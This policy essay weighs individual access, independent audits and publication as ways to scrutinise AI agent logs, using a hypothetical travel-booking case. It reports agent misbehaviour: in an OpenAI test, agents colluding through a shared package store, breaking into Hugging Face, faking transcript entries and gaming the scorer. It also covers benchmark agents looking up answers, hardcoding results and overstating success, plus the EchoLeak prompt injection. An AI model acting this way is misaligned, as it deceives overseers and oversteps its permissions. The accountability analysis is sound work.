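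Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a different right. If a deployer's decision seriously affects someone, they can ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, if the person considers that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected job applicant could use it, but Tom could not, because Annex III does not cover travel booking. The deployer would write the applicant's explanation, and Article 86 would not give the applicant a right to check it against the log.

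A court can order more. In a full civil claim in England, each side normally has to disclose documents that damage its own case as well as those that help it. Tom's lawyers could seek the developer's instructions and the full reasoning, and the judge could restrict who read them. But a claim for one fare, the kind of dispute an ordinary person is most likely to have, would go to the small-claims track. That duty does not apply there, and each side usually produces only the documents it wants to rely on, so Tom would be less likely to get the log.

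Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. That presumption would be powerful in a case like *Benavides*. The directive applies to products, including software, put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, property damage and some loss of data, but not a lost fare.

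| Route | What Tom would probably get | What Ana would probably get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15 | His data from entries 5 and 7–10, without the token or Ana's private details | Her data from entries 2–4, 6, 9 and 10, without Tom's private details |
| AI Act Article 86 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Small claim in England | Whatever the agency chose to rely on | The same |
| Larger civil claim in England | Most of the relevant entries, perhaps including entry 1 under restrictions | The same |

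### Who would ask, and what they could read

Hardly anyone would probably use individual access over small losses, as its critics can point out, but the number of requests is a poor measure of the number of errors. The Lepton operator brought in an accountant over £76.09. Most people would have paid, and the Post Office could have taken their payments as a sign that its figures were right.

Another objection is that raw logs are unreadable to most people. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) give an example from a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer. A user who wanted to check the answer would have had to read a communication log of 7,230 words, about the length of a research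 paper.

Passi and Singh also observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing AI agents. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged those figures across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all, and by chance the result was close enough to pass. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. The log was valuable to them, but they knew the correct method and reviewing agents was their job.

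That is a small and unusual sample, and Passi and Singh were mainly interested in people supervising agents at work. Tom only needs to know why the agent cancelled his booking, not whether it is reliable in general, and five or six entries would be enough for that. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list auditability and legibility as separate principles for managing AI agents, and Tom needs both. The agency must keep the whole record, but it should give him a part he can understand.

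Passi and Singh recommend this kind of selective transparency, fitted to the task and the reader. They suggest, for example, letting users click on part of an agent's output to see the steps behind it. For Tom, the equivalent would be a receipt, sent automatically when the agent cancelled his booking:

> At 09:02 today our AI agent cancelled your Friday flight to Lisbon at another customer's request. It found your booking reference in an email. The name on the booking did not match the customer's. If you did not agree to this, you can contact us and a member of staff will check the record.

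This receipt takes less than a minute to read and does not identify Ana or reveal the token. It also reaches people who would never think to ask. The agency's software should build the receipt from the tool calls and replies, because a model's account of its own work can be incomplete or wrong. A receipt based on the model's message to Ana would have repeated the mistake in that message.

Receipts risk shifting blame onto users. Passi and Singh warn that people who nominally supervise an agent can end up taking the blame for failures they had no real power to prevent. If Ana overlooked a receipt with Tom's name on it, the agency might argue that the loss was now her fault. The law should treat the receipt as the agency's account to her, and her failure to read it should not excuse the agency's mistake.

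The receipt would not settle every dispute. The agency might leave something out, or Tom might need the developer's instructions to show who should pay. A representative, such as a lawyer or consumer group, could then read the fuller record for him and agree to keep Ana's details and the developer's secrets confidential. The GDPR already lets people authorise a suitable non-profit organisation to complain to the authorities on their behalf. Passi and Singh also recommend that deployers secure access to incident logs before they adopt an agent, so that access does not depend on "vendor goodwill" after something goes wrong. If the agency had secured this access by contract, it could obtain the reasoning in entries 6 and 9, and Tom's representative could demand it from the agency.

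A representative can also compare cases. In the Horizon litigation, the claimants' expert could study error reports from many branches, which no branch operator had been able to do alone. A consumer group with forty complaints about cancelled flights might notice that the agent had taken the booking reference from somebody else's email every time, a pattern no passenger could see from their own case alone.

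## The case for independent auditors and investigators

A consumer group with forty complaints can't tell whether they came from a thousand cancellations or a million. An auditor who could read the agency's logs would draw a random sample of all its cancellations, including those nobody complained about, and compare the customer's name with the passenger's in each. If the auditor checked 3,000 and found no mistakes, they could be fairly confident that the agent cancelled the wrong flight less than once in a thousand times, because an error rate of one in a thousand would leave a sample that size free of mistakes only about 5% of the time.

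To do this, the auditor would have to read Ana's profile, Tom's email and perhaps the developer's instructions. Nobody involved would want those published, but they would have much less reason to object to an auditor who had passed a security check, signed a confidentiality agreement and would publish only findings. Because the auditor doesn't work for the company, the auditor can also report what the company would rather leave out, as Cruise left out the dragging.

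Auditors can also work across companies and see material that no company would show its rivals. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* counted 44 incidents. For that report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' full reasoning.

Even preparing for an outside reader can reveal mistakes, as Anthropic's late discovery of the January break-in showed. Outsiders can also test the monitoring. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

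### What to report and what to keep

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what an investigator needs to find the cause of an incident. It sorts causes into three groups. System factors come from how a company built the agent, such as its training or standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted.

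Tom's case has all three. Entry 1 contained an instruction to avoid needless questions, the token gave access to every booking, and the model attributed the reference it had found to the wrong person.

The paper recommends putting some of the evidence in the incident report and keeping the rest for investigators who ask for it:

| Evidence | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
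| Action logs | Redacted logs, or relevant parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times and pseudonymous identifiers |
| The system | The exact version, links to public documentation, and settings that are not sensitive | Training methods, test results and a record of changes; in severe cases, access to the model |
| Tools | What each tool is, its version, what it lets an agent do and what access it requires | What the agent did with the tool, what came back, how it got access, and any errors |

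Developers and deployers would keep complete logs for a set period by default and extend that period if an incident needed more investigation. They could keep logs longer where mistakes are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent can make purchases through a user's account.

A vulnerability called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, shows why the second column isn't enough. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal a user's private data. Microsoft fixed the problem, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public notices about it whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a request from the user, or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. The two faults might need different repairs. To tell them apart and judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate, an investigator would need the email, the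 model's reasoning and the record of changes to Copilot's defences.

A model's written reasoning might still mislead investigators, since it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer. That is one reason to give them access to the model, so they can rerun the incident. The paper also acknowledges that regulators may lack the expertise to use all this, and that there is no good way to turn a private investigation into public accountability. It suggests releasing part of the data or regularly reporting trends.

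### METR at OpenAI

The fullest example so far of outsiders reading agents' logs comes from one of OpenAI's own tests. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can exploit a particular software flaw. The benchmark's designers estimated that 30–40% of the target programs could not be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. These agents were taking a test and had no customers, so their transcripts raised fewer privacy problems than transcripts from a travel agency's agents would.

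Three people produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026): Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Agents had been using similar message boards in training since May, and they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not look into either. They had seven permitted questions:

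- Which models took part, and were they meant for release?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason?
- Did they try to conceal what they did?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI had asked for the last question. The investigators could not ask the questions a regulator would probably have started with: how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were any good.

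They also could not do re-runs like Anthropic's, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model, an internal research prototype that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access either.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether the set was complete, the investigators tried to trace 100 random messages from the message board to the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some the investigators already had, chosen by a simple search for the board's address. With these, the investigators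 found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and traced another six to an agent.

The investigators learned from the larger set, and only on their third visit, that agents had successfully faked entries in their own transcripts, so that an entry showed one command when the agent had run another. They found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they spotted were small, obvious tests, but they could have missed subtler ones.

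Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far more than three people could read. The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. One of these analysis agents left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, and an analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Another analysis agent then suggested that the summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

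The investigators expected that other errors remained, and they could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them. They also ran out of time to read much of what some of their searches found. The work used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free. That is about $300 per transcript, which may be more than Tom's fare cost.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to quote only 30 publicly, so they paraphrased others. They stated that, apart from redactions they had noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

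Still, the investigators added a good deal to what OpenAI had disclosed. Earlier accounts had put one or two agents behind the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had reported that its agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They also searched for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though at most six had briefly considered it.

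OpenAI published its own 37-page report the same day, covering what happened before and after the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted OpenAI's disclosure that agents had gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud systems. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company brought in other outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

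The investigation is good evidence that outsiders can correct and extend a company's account of a known incident. It is weaker evidence that they would find an incident the company had missed, because OpenAI had already announced the break-in.

### The terms of access

METR's policy is to take no payment from companies for independent assessments, though it accepts free use of their models. Its other terms have varied. It read an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 for its March 2026 review of that report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of another report.

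The embedded access that Anthropic announced in October goes much further. Six METR employees have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, as Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

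Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a more limited arrangement. Starting in early December, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar faults. OpenAI approves the staff who take part.

| Arrangement | Records seen | Who pays | Who can redact | What may be published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
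| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, spring 2026 | Unredacted reports and supporting material | No payment to METR | Anthropic, on request | METR's opinion of the reports |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board | No payment; free use of models | OpenAI, for any non-public information | Answers to seven questions |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, August–October 2026 | Internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use | No payment; free use of models | Anthropic, for any non-public information | Conclusions, and whether they depend on redacted evidence |
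| METR's embedded access at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have them | No payment to METR | Anthropic, in categories set in advance | METR's assessments, and its view of any redactions |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Selected models, tests and transcripts, including full reasoning | No payment; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | OpenAI, for non-public information | Findings on released models only |

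All five arrangements are with developers, so none of them would reach the travel agency's own copy of Tom's log.

A company's right to redact an auditor's report can matter more than the auditor's right to read the company's records. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's team had worked at the company for over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this because, under an approach it published in October, it insists on being free to tell readers whether a company redacted anything and whether the findings depend on the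 redacted material.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full version. Anthropic refused on 4 December. Its reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. That request is hard to refuse on Anthropic's own reasoning, because giving a committee of MPs a confidential copy need not help a rival developer.

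METR's access revealed something the public would otherwise have missed. In August, Anthropic published a risk report claiming that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version said it was plausible that the overall effect was larger, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR, which had read the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The records in both reviews were mostly research data, but a company could just as easily soften its public account of an agent's transcripts.

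### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system in a two-year randomised trial of 473 factories.

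About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A second team went back unannounced to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors made them up. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

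The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the random assignment, the central payment or the repeat measurements mattered most. METR already takes no fee from the company. But the company still chooses METR, and nobody repeats METR's checks, which would be difficult when the transcripts stay on the company's machines. The plants also had to fear a regulator once auditors reported accurate readings, while an auditor's report on an AI agent may not lead to action by any regulator.

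### Depending on goodwill

A developer that dislikes one of METR's reports can decline to invite it back, withdraw free access to its models or choose a more lenient evaluator. METR's investigators wrote that they knew their report might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it, though they stood by their conclusions. Critics can fairly object that OpenAI got credit for an independent investigation after choosing its dates and agreeing on its questions in advance, and that METR should have publicly refused those terms.

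If METR had refused, though, the public would have had only OpenAI's account. METR also had some leverage, because it could publish the limits of what it had seen. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after their drafts pointed out gaps in the data, and the second of these visits produced the evidence of faked entries. Greenblatt (2026) said the data OpenAI had shared set an excellent precedent. Transluce's agreement includes this kind of leverage. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions, and OpenAI's board-level safety committee will get an unredacted copy.

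These are real improvements, but they work only on companies that care what METR's readers think and are willing to let an evaluator in. The developers most in need of an audit may never ask for one. A company also can't safely admit everyone who asks, since each new reader is another possible source of leaks, and METR has had security incidents of its own. The Decoder reported that METR wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents, or at least to review the company's own investigation.

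### Cockpit recordings

After a plane crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, can take the flight recorders without the airline's consent. One of them records the pilots' voices. That recording may be the best evidence of what went wrong, but it may also contain private conversation and the last words of people who died.

A small group listens to the cockpit voice recording in the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) laboratory and writes a transcript. US law forbids the NTSB to release the audio but requires the agency to publish the parts of the transcript that bear on the accident. In a lawsuit, a judge can let the parties hear more if the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial, under an order that keeps what they hear confidential.

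The airline and the aircraft's manufacturer send technical experts to help the NTSB, because they know the aircraft best. They can't send lawyers or insurers, and the NTSB alone decides the probable cause. The same arrangement for AI agents would address the developers' argument about expertise without letting them write the findings. An equivalent body could read Ana's mailbox search and the developer's instructions in full, ask the developer's engineers to explain them, and publish only the log entries that explained the mistake.

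The comparison has limits. Plane crashes are hard to hide, and serious ones are rare enough to investigate individually in detail. Agents make far more mistakes, most small and many unnoticed, so investigators would have to pick the worst and sample the rest. The NTSB's purpose is to prevent accidents, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages so that people will speak freely to investigators. Even if a similar body explained why the agent cancelled Tom's flight, he would still need his own access to the log to get his fare back.

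### What regulators can demand

European regulators will have some of the NTSB's powers. Article 21 of the EU AI Act will let a national authority demand a high-risk system's automatic logs from its provider, if the provider controls them. This power is due to take effect with the postponed logging duties, and neither will cover Tom's travel agent. If Tom complained, a data-protection authority could already order the agency to hand over the personal data and other information needed to investigate.

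The European Commission has stronger powers over developers of general-purpose models, and has been able to use them since August 2026. Article 91 allows it to demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance, which could plausibly include transcripts. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

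Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, but only once a model is on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* pointed out that the main model in that attack was never on the market. A developer may run its least tested agents for months before selling them, so this gap includes some of the logs investigators would most want to read.

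In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If developers choose and pay their own auditors, the arrangement will look a lot like Gujarat's before the trial. A state could instead assign auditors at random from an approved list, pay them from a levy on developers, and have a second team re-read some of the same transcripts. The second reading would be a less exact check than measuring a factory's emissions twice, because two competent readers may disagree about whether a model was reckless, but they should at least agree on whether the name on a booking matched the customer's.

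## The case for publishing logs

Even if the state assigned two teams of auditors to the travel agency, it would still be choosing who read the agency's logs, and the auditors would choose what to look for. If the agency published the logs, anyone could read them for any purpose, including people neither the agency nor the state would have thought to ask.

Supporters of publishing logs argue that it would let anyone check a company's claims without having to trust the company or its auditor. They also argue that nobody could deny access to hostile readers, and that readers could build on each other's findings because they would all have the same material.

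Transluce, which is about to read OpenAI's transcripts in private, has argued for public scrutiny since it began. In its 2024 founding letter, it wrote that how people decide whether a model is safe to release "must be a matter of public conversation". In 2026 it called for a public science of model behaviour, in which researchers would put models in simulated situations, such as a conversation with a vulnerable user, and publish the transcripts with the tests. Readers could notice behaviour that the researchers weren't measuring, show that a test was misleading, or reuse parts of it in their own tests. Transluce argues that developers' own reports rarely contain enough information to hold the developers to account, and that new models appear too fast for a few evaluators to keep up.

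Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large AI companies, also objects to relying on private disclosure in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). It says that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly have companies share information privately, and that this can't create public trust on its own.

Transluce's proposal is mainly about tests, which can use invented users. Transluce doesn't ask a travel agency to publish its customers' conversations. Transluce may gain if more people read transcripts, since it makes Docent, a program for searching them. It has told donors that earned revenue provides about 20% of its funding and that it wants this share to grow.

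### The answers in the project history

SWE-bench is a widely used test of programming agents. It gives an agent a real bug from a public software project and the code from before developers fixed it. Hidden tests then check the repair. The benchmark publishes agents' runs as well as their scores.

In September 2025, Jacob Kahn, Felix Kreuk and colleagues at Meta reported that some agents being tested on fixing software bugs had looked up the fixes. The agents' copy of the code came with the project's history, including the later changes that fixed the bugs. In one run, Claude 4 Sonnet identified that a later version of the software had already fixed the bug and set out to apply the same fix.

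SWE-bench's maintainers hadn't known about the loophole. They had written code to hide the later history, believed it worked, and read many runs without noticing the problem. They said only recent models had begun to use the loophole. The benchmark had been public for nearly two years by then, but Claude 4 Sonnet had been out for less than four months, so if the maintainers were right, outside readers caught the behaviour fairly soon after it started. It is unclear whether the companies that trained the models had already seen it in their own logs.

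The maintainers fixed the test and estimated that the loophole had affected a tiny fraction of runs, although they had made only a quick search and had no automatic way to check the old ones. They also started building a website where anyone could browse and search the runs. At the time, readers had to download the runs from cloud storage, which probably kept many people from looking.

The same thing happened elsewhere even after the discovery. In 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, removed the project history from two later benchmarks, blocked most internet access and ran the agents again. It found a growing gap between scores under the ordinary conditions and scores under the stricter ones. Cursor now prefers tests built from private code, partly because agents can't look up the answers, but these tests are harder for outsiders to check.

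Evaluators can find leaks of this kind without publishing anything. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, had the logs from its own test and a reason to read them, and it realised that agents had found the solution to a security challenge in one of the test's configuration files.

A company that benefits from a high score has less reason to look for cheating. Terminal-Bench, a test of how well agents use a computer's command line, credits its community with identifying several cases. OpenBlock had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent, and it apologised publicly after the benchmark removed its results. QuantFlow had uploaded the test files with its agent, which the company says was an accident. Another company's agent had downloaded solutions from the internet. Terminal-Bench now requires a record of every run that passes and has an AI model check each record for shortcuts.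 OpenBlock's case is stronger evidence for letting outsiders read logs than the SWE-bench discovery, because whoever encrypted the solutions presumably knew they were there.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The largest of these releases came from a group led by researchers at Princeton. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They published all the logs, which contain about 2.5 billion tokens (words or word fragments) from language model calls.

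There was too much text for anyone to read unaided, so the team used Docent to search 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks. They wrote a set of rules for each kind of behaviour, and GPT-5 applied the rules to every transcript. People then checked samples of the flagged transcripts for three of the rules and agreed with the model in 87%, 94% and 100% of cases. The team didn't measure how many cases the model had missed, because that would have meant reading long transcripts in which it had found nothing.

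In eight cases, agents found the answers to a web-research test online instead of doing the research. Other agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass tests. In a simulated airline service desk, agents paid with the wrong credit card, and one charged $2,010 to a customer with a $1,000 budget. A score would record each of these bookings as a failed task, the same as if the agent had done nothing.

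The team also found test examples in an agent that came with the airline benchmark. The team had already spent about $1,000 running that agent and had to discard the results. But the people who found these problems had made the logs themselves, and they caught the problems before publication. This is evidence that reading logs is useful, but it is little evidence that extra readers would help.

A later paper on the same benchmark, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), examined runs from 13 models, some of them newer, and concluded that 25 of the 50 airline tasks were faulty. Some answer keys broke the airline's own policy, some instructions were ambiguous, and one booking had mismatched names in the database. Excluding these tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent got right in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

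After finishing, they learned that a team at Amazon had already reported many of the same faults. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks. The benchmark had been public since June 2024, and a newer version from 2025 had already fixed several known problems. The agreement makes the findings more credible, but the teams duplicated much of each other's work. Kirgis and colleagues complain that such findings are scattered across blog posts, papers and social media, and they propose a public register of each benchmark's known faults so that later readers can find them.

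Researchers can also use published runs to answer questions that nobody had in mind when the runs were made. In March 2026, METR took runs that the research group Epoch AI had published for the coding benchmark SWE-bench and paid maintainers of the software projects to review the agents' repairs. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that had passed the automatic tests.

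### Wikipedia's bots

Wikipedia has let software edit its articles for more than twenty years, and it records every edit in public. Operators must give each bot its own account with a name that identifies it as a bot, according to *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016). Other editors can undo an edit with one click.

On the English Wikipedia, a bot also needs permission from a group of volunteers before it can edit articles. Geiger and Halfaker (2018) explain in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* that the group approves each bot for a specific task. The operator must answer other editors' concerns, or the group can withdraw its approval.

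Wikipedia editors applied these rules to an AI agent called TomWikiAssist in March 2026. The agent began editing in the first week of the month and was run by Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the company Covexent, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). It wrote several articles, including one on Constitutional AI, a method for training models. Malwarebytes reported that a volunteer editor noticed one entry looked machine-written and asked about it. The agent admitted that it was an AI and had no approval. Editors blocked it for running unapproved bot scripts, and by 12 March it had published a blog post accepting that the block followed Wikipedia's rules, according to Gizmodo.

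A volunteer caught the agent and others stopped it within 11 days. This one case doesn't show how quickly editors usually catch such agents. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* reported that Ilyas Lebleu worried an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day". Lebleu proposed the stricter rules on AI-written text that Wikipedia adopted the same month.

The operator knew that the editor was an AI, but the other editors had to ask. Wikipedia's history records what an account changed and when, but not the agent's instructions or reasoning, so it is closer to the airline's record of Tom's cancellation than to the full log. This was still enough for a stranger to spot the problem, because anyone could read the articles. Editors could also undo the agent's work, whereas Tom may not get his seat back.

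### Code that agents write in public

Programming agents now propose many changes, called pull requests, to public software projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. A project's maintainers decide whether to merge each pull request into the software. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes a collection of 932,791 pull requests by agents, which researchers identified from account names, labels and other public traces.

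Maintainers are usually the first to notice a fault, and they can reject the change before it does harm. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that maintainers accepted 83.8% of pull requests written with Claude Code, compared with 91.0% of those written by people, and took about the same time to review both kinds. They merged most of the accepted changes without revision.

But a public record doesn't always get a close reading. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 closed pull requests by agents in popular projects and found that 1,249, about 11%, had no comment from a human. Some maintainers may have read the code and had nothing to add. Earlier studies summarized in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that, among rejected requests examined by hand, a common reason for rejection was that reviewers had abandoned them. These projects had active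 maintainers, who had more reason to read the changes than a stranger would have to read a travel agency's logs.

A pull request shows the finished code but usually not how the agent wrote it. *SWE-chat* (2026) fills some of this gap with almost 18,000 full sessions that developers chose to publish from more than 700 public projects. The sessions include the users' requests, the agents' replies and the tool calls, and they come from ordinary work rather than benchmark runs.

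SWE-chat, a public collection of coding agent sessions, came out in April 2026. That summer, Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* checked 4,788 of its sessions for agents that had overstated their success, for example by declaring an unfinished task done. It found severe cases in 1.8%, or about 86 sessions. Some users had probably noticed, but none could have worked out the rate from their own sessions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combined SWE-chat with another public collection to study 20,574 sessions, and *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) used SWE-chat to compare what agents had planned and reported with what they had done. These studies are the best support for the claim that findings accumulate, since none of the groups needed a company's permission to begin.

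### From public code to private email

Outsiders could catch these mistakes partly because the tasks were public. Anyone could compare the agent's fix for a SWE-bench bug with the correct one in the project's history. But a stranger reading the travel agency's logs would not know which flight Ana meant. The mismatched names would be a clue but not proof, since people sometimes cancel a colleague's booking.

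Most of the material was also impersonal. Even so, *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), which built a new collection from the already redacted SWE-chat, made a second pass to replace email addresses and other personal details. The log of a mailbox search would contain far more of these, including details about people who, like Tom's father, never consented. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* covers only programming agents. It considered two other public collections but left them out, because one recorded clicks without any of the agent's writing and the researchers did not process the other in time.

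Readers also had a reason to look, because rival companies and researchers care about benchmark scores, and maintainers have to deal with any problems in the code they merge. Few people would volunteer to read a million flight cancellations, but a consumer group could pay a modest sum to have an AI model compare the names in every published one. Somebody looking for affairs, illnesses or passwords could search the same logs just as cheaply.

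AI Village, a public experiment run by the nonprofit Sage, is closer to an agent with a mailbox. It gives agents open-ended goals and lets anyone watch what they do. On 25 December 2025, the goal was to perform "random acts of kindness", and an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 sent an unwanted thank-you email to the programmer Rob Pike, who was furious. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) covered the incident the next day. According to AI Village's own summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, the agents had sent hundreds of such emails to well-known programmers and changed course after some of them complained.

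Anyone could have seen the agents preparing these emails, but the agents changed their behaviour because recipients complained. The public timeline, which Gizmodo called "headache-inducing", was more useful afterwards, because it connected the emails to the day's goal. Tom, too, would probably notice the mistake himself and then use the log to understand it.

The travel agency could still get some benefits of publication without exposing its customers. It could test its agent with the real instructions and tools but invented passengers, and publish those runs in full. Transluce proposes something similar. An outsider might suggest a test in which the newest email about Lisbon came from a colleague and contained the colleague's booking reference. If the agent cancelled the colleague's flight, the agency could fix the fault before Tom lost his seat. But published tests can find only the faults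 that somebody thinks to test for, and customers do things that testers don't expect.

### Agents used by public bodies

A separate argument for publication applies when a government agency or local council uses an agent. Unlike a customer who distrusts a travel agency and can book elsewhere, a resident can't choose another council to decide on a parking permit or a benefit claim. Residents also pay for the agent through their taxes. If people are owed an account of what their own agents do, it is natural to think that a public body owes the public an account of what its agent does.

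In the UK, freedom-of-information law already lets anyone ask a public authority for information it holds, without giving a reason, and the authority normally has to answer within 20 working days. The law also covers information that a company holds on the authority's behalf, so a council could not refuse a request merely because its agent's logs were on a supplier's servers. In the United States, the federal Freedom of Information Act covers records that an agency has created or obtained and that it controls. A log that a supplier keeps for its own purposes may fall outside both laws, so public access may depend on the contract between the public body and the supplier.

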